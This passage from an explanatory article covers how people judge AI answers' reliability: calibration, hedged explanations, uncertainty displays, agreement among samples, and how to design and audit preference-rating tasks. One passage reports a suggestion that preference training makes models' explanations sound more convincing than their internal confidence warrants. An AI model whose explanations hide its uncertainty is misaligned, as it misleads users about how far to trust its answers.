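Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, a result that is too high by chance in one band can't cancel one that is too low in another. For the perfectly calibrated system, the average error is 7 percentage points with 20 answers in one band and about 1.4 with 500.

Stating the odds in advance may protect trust when an answer turns out wrong. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of ice made better decisions than those who only received advice on whether to salt. Advice that is best on average sometimes leads to salting that turns out to be unnecessary, and people may stop following it after a few such cases.

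### What people learn from a model's explanation

A system that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help readers find the wrong answers. Finding them requires *discrimination*, which researchers often measure with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

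*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models' confidence and people's estimates separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants didn't see. The AUC, a measure of this separation, was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and 0.59 to 0.60 for participants when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

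Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants used to a chatbot's ordinary performance would expect more. The models are now old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

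In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants' confidence closely followed the confidence the models expressed. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the hedge matched the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

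A model with a reasonable internal estimate can still write an explanation that hides it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happens because raters prefer long, detailed explanations and training on their preferences makes models sound too convincing.

Even a reader who knew the model's confidence exactly would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gives by withholding low-confidence ones, it would have to discard more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer at most about 40, with two wrong.

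### Percentages, frequencies and dots

Readers have to guess what probability a hedge such as "somewhat sure" stands for. A percentage states the probability, and a frequency such as "8 out of 10" expresses it as cases they can picture. Kay and colleagues cite work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which people solved probability problems correctly more often when the problems used frequencies.

Those problems didn't involve a run of results, where "8 out of 10" could have a drawback. The phrase literally describes the ten-ball urn in Rabin's model, so it might encourage readers to expect exactly two wrong answers in every ten. This is a conjecture based on the model. A developer could reduce the risk by adding the range to expect. For example, a calibrated system at 80% confidence gets between 13 and 19 of 20 answers right about 96% of the time.

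When the uncertain quantity is a number, such as a cost or an arrival time, a display can show the whole range of possibilities. Kay and colleagues designed the *quantile dotplot* to do this on a phone screen. The software divides the predicted arrival times of a bus into, say, 20 equally likely intervals and draws one dot for each. If three dots lie to the left of the ten-minute mark, the bus has about a 15% chance of arriving within ten minutes. The software could instead place the dots by sampling arrival times at random, but the plot would then change between viewings, and an unrepresentative sample would mislead people.

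To read an ordinary probability curve, the viewer must compare areas under the line, which the blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* describes as error-prone. If the plot shows a few dots instead, the viewer has the easier task of counting them, and people recognise groups of up to about four at a glance.

Kay and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 541 people, most of whom already used a bus-tracking app, estimated the chance that a bus would arrive by a given time. When the true chance was 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the forecast was shown as 20 dots and 13 when it was shown as a curve. A plot with 100 dots did no better than the curve, probably because few people will count that many. The advantage of 20 dots is modest, and participants found the curve more attractive.

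Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested how uncertainty displays affect decisions, in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Dotplots led to more consistent decisions than a control display and outperformed statements of uncertainty in words and numbers.

A dotplot is less useful when an AI answer is simply right or wrong, because sixteen dots for "right" and four for "wrong" give the same information as "80%".

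### Do animated draws invite people to see streaks?

A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw. Viewers can see how often B exceeds A by watching for a while, without needing to understand a symbol such as an error bar.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested the idea on 288 people, with 96 assigned to each format. They saw measurements of two chemicals in seawater, A and B, and estimated how often B was higher. A violin plot is a shape that is wider where values are more common. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

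| True chance that B is higher | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |

The static plots did so badly that Hullman and colleagues checked their instructions and records for a mistake, but they found none. The comparison is a little unfair in the 85% case, because A and B rise and fall together and only the animation shows this. The animation was worse than the static plots for estimating the average of a single, widely varying quantity. Estimates from the animation also have unavoidable sampling error. If the true chance is 66%, a viewer who counts 25 frames perfectly can still be wrong by up to about 19 points at the 95% level, and one who counts 100 frames by up to about 9.

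Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, gave people a task closer to reading the news. Participants looked at a year of monthly job figures and decided whether employment was growing or flat, using a display of how much each trend could vary by chance. In the first experiment, 50 people reached the same accuracy with animated displays as with error bars when the evidence, measured as the ratio of the two trends' likelihoods, was about a fifth as strong.

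The second experiment compared animated lines with a static picture of many lines. Animation helped when each frame lasted 400 milliseconds, but the advantage was smaller and statistically unreliable at 100 milliseconds. Most people did about equally well with either display, and the difference came largely from a few who did very badly with the static one.

An animation of independent draws will contain streaks. Participants in Hullman and colleagues' experiment typically watched 89 frames per task. If B is higher 59% of the time, the longest streak of frames with B higher is usually about seven, which lasts nearly three seconds. A viewer could mistake this for a trend, or feel that A is due to be higher next. Someone who stops watching after a striking streak would also have seen a biased sample.

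Neither Hullman and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues tested whether viewers read meaning into the order of the frames, and there appears to be no published test. Hullman and colleagues ordered the frames at random and left other orders to future work. The accurate estimates in the table suggest that streaks don't badly distort people's sense of the overall odds, but the studies didn't ask viewers what they expected from the next frame.

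Watching draws might even correct people's ideas about chance. Long blocks of coin flips did so in Farmer and colleagues' experiment, but very short ones had no significant effect. By analogy, an animation could teach viewers what chance looks like if it is long, but not if it is very short. An experimenter could test this by showing some viewers the frames in random order and others the same frames with the long streaks broken up. The question doesn't arise for a quantile dotplot, because all the dots appear together.

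### Showing two or three answers

Developers can't plot essays as dots on a scale, but they can show people several samples. In one online experiment, researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages to read that they knew came from an AI. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had adapted the passages from real ChatGPT answers so that they differed little apart from the answer. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

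People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension. Both figures come from a regression that accounts for how many passages were right. Without that adjustment, comprehension was about the same whether or not the passages conflicted. Some participants said the disagreement made them stop and think.

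The benefit for comprehension appeared with two passages but not with three. The experimenters also resampled their data to imitate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, people understood more with two passages than with one, and less with three than with one. The experimenters suggest that three passages are tiring to read and that people follow the majority.

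Participants often gave up a right answer when most or all of the passages they read agreed on a wrong one. Nineteen people gave the right answer at the start and then read only wrong passages, and 18 of them changed to the wrong answer. Another 16 started with the right answer and read two wrong passages and one right one, and 11 of them abandoned it. These groups are small, and everyone answered the same question, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

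Following the majority of three samples exaggerates whatever the model tends to do. If each independent sample is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, recruited 19 people at a university, nearly all of them students. Each participant saw a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to the same question, one set with similar passages highlighted in colour. The researchers found no significant effects on trust or on how human the model seemed, but a study this small could easily have missed one. In interviews, several participants treated consistency as a sign of accuracy, but one took differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge because together they contained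 more facts.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reaction in a small exploratory study. When people returned to a task, their confidence in their answer rose in 19 cases, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 20. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among samples is good evidence against one kind of error, random guessing. Suppose a model doesn't know when someone was born and picks one of ten years at random each time. The chance that five samples all give the same year is 1 in 10,000, so if all five agree, the model is almost certainly not guessing this way.

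The samples could still agree because the model has learned something false. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 90% of them it gives the right answer in nine samples out of ten, and on the other 10% it has learned something false and gives the wrong answer just as consistently. A user asks one question ten times and gets "yes" eight times. Both kinds of question produce an eight-to-two split equally often, so the odds that "yes" is right are 9 to 1, and a hundred more samples would not improve them.

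A reader who treats the samples as ten independent witnesses would be far too confident. Each draw is right 82% of the time overall, so eight witnesses against two would seem to favour "yes" by

(0.82 / 0.18)⁶ ≈ 9,000 to 1.

For a given question, the draws are independent, but they all share the model's misconception. Overlooking this is a different mistake from the gambler's fallacy, and a reader who understands coin flips perfectly could still make it.

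A question from Swoopes and colleagues' study shows the problem in real output. Of three unrelated girls, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which girl has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers in one display began by naming Keira, even though several of the eight went on to explain that her brother must be younger. A reader who checked the reasoning would have done better than one who chose the most common answer.

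Real models make both kinds of error, so agreement between answers is useful but limited. The *semantic entropy* method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that its AUC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. This is well above guessing, but the method still misses many wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

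Agreement among several AI agents is weaker evidence that an answer is right when they rely on the same information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates in which three agents had to reach a consensus. On one set of 114 ethics questions, they were right about 88% of the time without extra information. Accuracy fell to 72% when one agent received a false fact and to 55% when all three received it. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are likely to make different mistakes, as when a model's answer from memory matches the result of a calculation.

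## Designing and auditing a rating task

A developer can't stop a rater from feeling that a bad answer is due, but can control the order of the items, the side on which each answer appears and the instructions. Some of these choices turn an error that raters share into noise that averages out, and others let the developer measure the error afterwards.

### Choices and their costs

Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker, so that errors caused by the previous item mostly cancel in the average. They say the usual practice in paid online labelling is to shuffle the items once and show every worker the same order. The only extra work is storing each rater's order. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar precaution, a new random order for every session.

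Unless the responses are randomly assigned to sides, a developer can't tell a preference for one position from a difference between models, as happened with the NVIDIA data. Most of the gap that Wang and colleagues found there came from slight preferences, which were 18.5% for the second response and 14.8% for the first. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) randomised the sides and found that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. That is good evidence against a general preference for one side, but not against serial dependence, because a rater who alternated between left and right would also choose each side half the time.

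Hiding model names from raters stops a model's reputation or recent run of wins from directly influencing their next choice. It takes almost no effort, though raters may still recognise a model by its style.

**Repeated items.** Showing a rater the same pair twice, with different neighbours each time, reveals how much the label varies for identical text. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeats for 75 of its 1,047 judgements and left them out of the training data. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, so repeating 10% of the items could use up $50,000 of it. Raters may also remember their first answer. Wang points out that a person, unlike a model, can't answer the same question entirely afresh. Leaving a week between sessions, as in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduces this problem.

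**Several draws per prompt.** When ratings are used to judge a model, sampling several answers per prompt reduces the effect of a lucky one. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers each problem once and the results aren't paired by problem, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers per problem reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

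Human ratings are expensive, however, and extra draws from the same prompt aren't always the best use of them. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.04 between prompts and 0.17 within a prompt. With 400 labels, rating one answer to each of 400 prompts gives a standard error of 2.3 points, while rating four answers to each of 100 prompts gives 2.9. A developer who can easily find more prompts should therefore add prompts rather than draws. Extra draws are more useful when the set of prompts is fixed, or when the developer wants to know how much the answers to one prompt vary.

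**Breaks between similar items.** The asylum judges' tendency to alternate their decisions was about twice as large within a day as from one day to the next, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gold and Hester in which people showed less of the gambler's fallacy after the coin had been allowed to "rest". Mathur and colleagues suggest a similar reason for finding no clear effect in the emotion ratings, since six other ratings came between successive ratings of the same emotion. A developer could mix prompts on different subjects so that similar ones seldom appear together, but raters would lose time adjusting to each new subject.

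Loan officers showed little or no tendency to follow one decision with its opposite when their pay depended on accuracy. The comparison scheme paid a flat amount for every approval, so it may have encouraged carelessness. Developers can pay raters for accuracy only where an answer can be checked, for example by running a program. Paying raters to agree with the majority would be a poor substitute, because it would reward errors that most raters share.

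**Telling raters how the items were drawn** takes only a few sentences, but it may not work. The loan officers knew that the order was random and that about two-thirds of the loans in the pool were good, and those on flat pay still reversed themselves. Rao and Hastie told people that a bingo machine drew red and blue equally often. Only 20% to 30% then predicted that a streak would continue, though both predictions were equally good. Calling a model's answers "random" could even make matters worse, if it leads raters to think of the model as a bingo machine instead of a skilled writer.

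### The trap in forced balance

It may seem fairer to give each rater a batch with exactly ten good answers and ten bad ones. But a fixed quota makes the next item partly predictable. If a shuffled batch of n items contains g good ones, the chance that the next item is good is

(g − 1)/(n − 1) after a good item, and g/(n − 1) after a bad one.

In a batch of n items, a good item is therefore less likely after a good item than after a bad one, by 1/(n − 1), whatever the quota. The difference is about 5 percentage points in a batch of 20, 20 points in a batch of six (as in the loan experiment) and 33 points in a batch of four. If good and bad items alternate, a rater who notices can predict whether each item is good without reading it.

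Suppose a rater knows that each batch of four contains two good answers. The first is clearly good, so the second has only a 1 in 3 chance of being good. Its text slightly favours "good", by 3 to 2, which would justify approval if good and bad answers were equally likely. Combining the two gives odds of

(1/2) × (3/2) = 3/4,

or a 43% chance that the answer is good, so the rater rejects it. In this batch the gambler's fallacy has become a correct guess. The rater will match the developer's answer key more often by using it, and a test of accuracy will make the rater look more skilled. But the label now depends on the answer's neighbour as well as its text, so it is less useful for training a reward model. The rater may also keep the habit in later sessions, where the items really are independent.

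Quotas do little harm in large batches if the order is random. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues studied each had 100 items, including 10 deliberately damaged translations and 10 written by a human expert. After a rater saw one expert translation, the chance that the next item was also an expert translation fell by only about one percentage point.

The safest method is to choose each item independently, for example with a 50% chance of drawing from the good answers. The batches will then often be uneven. About 12% of batches of 20 will have at least 14 items of the same kind.

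Left and right positions are easier to balance, because the developer can balance them across raters. For each pair, the software shows one arrangement to a randomly chosen half of the raters and the reverse to the others. Each pair is then balanced, but no rater can use earlier pairs to predict the next arrangement.

### Independent, stratified and diverse draws

The way a developer chooses outputs also limits what the ratings can show about the model.

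| Method | How the developer chooses outputs | What the ratings can show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Samples each output separately | How good the model's outputs usually are, and how often each kind occurs |
| Stratified draws | Sorts outputs into groups and samples a set number from each | How good each group is, and how good the model is overall if the groups' true shares are known |
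| Diverse draws | Looks for outputs that differ from one another | Which kinds of output people prefer, but not how often the model produces them |

Independent draws are the natural choice for measuring a model's ordinary performance, but they waste labels if the developer is interested in a rare behavior. If a model refuses 5% of requests, 100 independent draws would contain only about five refusals. A stratified sample of the same size could contain 50, which would give a much better estimate of how people rate refusals.

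The plain average of that stratified sample would be 50% approval, which is far too low. Weighting each group by its true share gives

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%,

the same figure that independent draws would give on average. The developer needs a separate set of independent draws to find the 5%, though a computer may be able to count refusals without human raters.

Diverse answers are useful when ordinary samples are too similar for people to express a preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the preferences. When the researchers drew four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model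 to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. Training on preferences between these more varied answers also made models better at learning what different people wanted.

The varied sets give a misleading picture of how the model normally behaves. If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, the 15% figure would imply that about 4% of independent answers were traditional. In the varied sets, 60% of the sets of four contain at least one traditional answer, so at least 15% of the answers are traditional. A rater who takes such a set for four ordinary draws will think the model's answers vary more than they do. Each answer also makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set, so a rater who expects the next answer to differ is right, as with forced balance.

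Some projects combine the methods. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes building sets of Reddit comments by first sampling comments with different levels of popularity and different emotional tones, then filling the remaining places with comments unlike those already chosen. The sets offer clear contrasts, but researchers could not use them to estimate what people on Reddit usually write.

### Auditing a log of labels

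To look for serial dependence, a developer needs a log that records the rater, the session, the order of the items, the side on which each answer appeared, and the label. The audit has four steps.

1. Code each label as 1 or 0. For single answers, 1 can mean approval. For pairs, it can mean that the rater chose the left answer.
2. Estimate the quality of each item from other raters who saw it in different orders. For a pair, this could be the share of them who preferred the answer that is now on the left.
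3. Leave out the first label of each session, which has no previous label, and fit the regression below to all the raters together.
4. Shuffle the order of each rater's items within each session, keeping every label with its item, and fit the regression again. Repeat this thousands of times to find out what β₁ would be if order had no effect.

The regression is

label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × item quality + β₃ × rater's average over the other items + error.

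A negative β₁ means raters tend to alternate. If the real β₁ is more extreme than 95% of the shuffled values, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffle is a fair comparison only if the software randomised the original order. The developer should also account for position in the session, because a rater who becomes more lenient over time will produce streaks even if no label affects the next.

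A simpler method seems to do the same job. For each rater, the developer subtracts the approval rate after a disapproval from the approval rate after an approval, and then averages the result over all raters. But this comparison is biased, for the same reason that misled the early basketball researchers. If a rater gives n independent labels, the expected difference is not zero but

−1/(n − 1).

When 20 labels are in random order, the expected approval rate is 1/19, or 5.3 percentage points, lower after an approval than after a disapproval. Suppose a rater approves 12 of the 20 answers. After an approval, 11 of the other 19 labels are approvals, so the expected approval rate is 11/19, or 57.9%. After a disapproval, all 12 approvals are among the other 19 labels, so the expected rate is 12/19, or 63.2%.

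This agrees with Miller and Sanjurjo's theorem for any sequence of at least three independent trials with the same chance of success, provided both rates can be calculated. The number of approvals cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the bias is 1/(n − 1) for both strict and lenient raters, the same as under a fixed quota. A quota creates real dependence between the items in a batch, but independent labels in a log only appear dependent because the calculation treats each rater's total as if it had been fixed in advance.

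The bias is larger than many real effects. Even on difficult pitches, umpires were only 3.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after another strike. A developer who used the simple comparison on 20 labels per rater would find an apparent gambler's fallacy larger than the umpires', even if the raters had none. Adding more raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Collecting more labels from each rater does reduce it, to about 1 point with 100 labels.

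Controlling for each rater's full average causes nearly the same bias, because that average includes the current label. If the total is fixed, an approval on the previous item leaves one fewer for the rest, including the current item. Controlling for the average over the *other* items avoids this bias. If order has no effect, the other 19 labels show how lenient the rater is, and it makes no difference which of them came just before the current one, so β₁ should be close to zero.

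This control needs many raters, because with only one it would reveal the current label. If the rater approved 12 of 20 answers, the average over the other 19 is 11/19 when the current label is an approval and 12/19 when it is a disapproval. For one rater, the developer can instead use the permutation test that Miller and Sanjurjo applied to each basketball player.

Some bias can remain if the average comes only from other sessions, as it did for the loan officers. A short record measures leniency imperfectly, so the previous label still contains some information about it. This pushes β₁ slightly upwards and could hide a small tendency to alternate.

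A negative β₁ wouldn't reveal its cause, since contrast and the gambler's fallacy can both produce one.

### Does training help?

Training can reduce some errors in reasoning, but the gambler's fallacy seems stubborn. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 university students. Some took a critical thinking class that taught five rules of reasoning, and the rest took other philosophy classes. The teachers introduced each rule with an easy case, such as a fair coin, and gave the students harder cases for the rest of the semester. The rule for the gambler's fallacy was "You should guess runs regress but doubt they even out," which means that after an unusual run, students should expect ordinary results, not a run in the opposite direction.

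The critical thinking class greatly reduced four biases, such as mistaking correlation for causation, and the improvement was still present 16 months later. But it didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy. An earlier study by the same researchers, with 147 students in the critical thinking class and 248 in other classes, had the same result. If a semester of practice doesn't help, a short warning at the start of a rating session may not either.

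Other kinds of training look more promising. Bishop and colleagues cite work by Morewedge and colleagues in which training videos reduced several biases for at least two months. One was reliance on representativeness, the best-known explanation of the gambler's fallacy. In the randomness experiments described earlier, people also did better when they were told after each string whether they were right, and their sense of chance improved after they watched long blocks of coin flips. Practice with feedback may work better than a verbal rule, but none of these experiments measured ratings of AI outputs.

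Clearer criteria, more time and tools for checking answers could also improve the labels without changing what raters believe about chance.

### The missing experiment

Lambert notes that researchers have barely studied how small changes to a rating screen affect the people who use it. To find out whether beliefs about chance affect preference labels, an experimenter would have to show the same outputs to several groups of raters and vary only what each group knows about the sampling.

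Such a study could follow the design of *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which people labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five versions of the task. In one version, people labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. The researchers found that the version affected the performance of models trained on the labels.

For AI preferences, the experimenter could prepare one set of answer pairs, many of them close in quality and some with a right answer that a computer can check. Every rater would see the pairs in a separate random order, with the sides also chosen at random and the model names hidden. The software would then assign each rater to one of three sets of instructions:

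- a note about something unrelated, such as how to use the screen;
- a note of the same length explaining that the model's answers are partly random;
- a note that also explains that the order and sides are random, so earlier pairs give no clue about which side has the better answer.

All three notes would be true. Comparing the last two would show whether the word "random" encourages the gambler's fallacy unless the experimenter also explains independence.

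The main result would be β₁ in each group. A randomly chosen half of the raters would also say, before seeing some of the pairs, which side they expected to have the better answer. This would show whether they held false expectations before any contrast between the texts could arise. The other half wouldn't be asked, because the question might create the expectation.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose raters who got the unrelated note were as prone to reversal as umpires on difficult pitches, and the fullest explanation removed that tendency. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 12,800 close comparisons in each group, or 256 raters judging 50 pairs each. If the tendency were as strong as in the event-order task, about 800 comparisons per group would be enough. Detecting a partial improvement would take more comparisons.

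If the fullest explanation corrected the raters' stated expectations and brought β₁ close to zero, false beliefs about chance probably caused the errors. If it corrected their expectations but they still switched sides as often as before, the cause would more likely be contrast, or a feeling that persists even when they know the odds.
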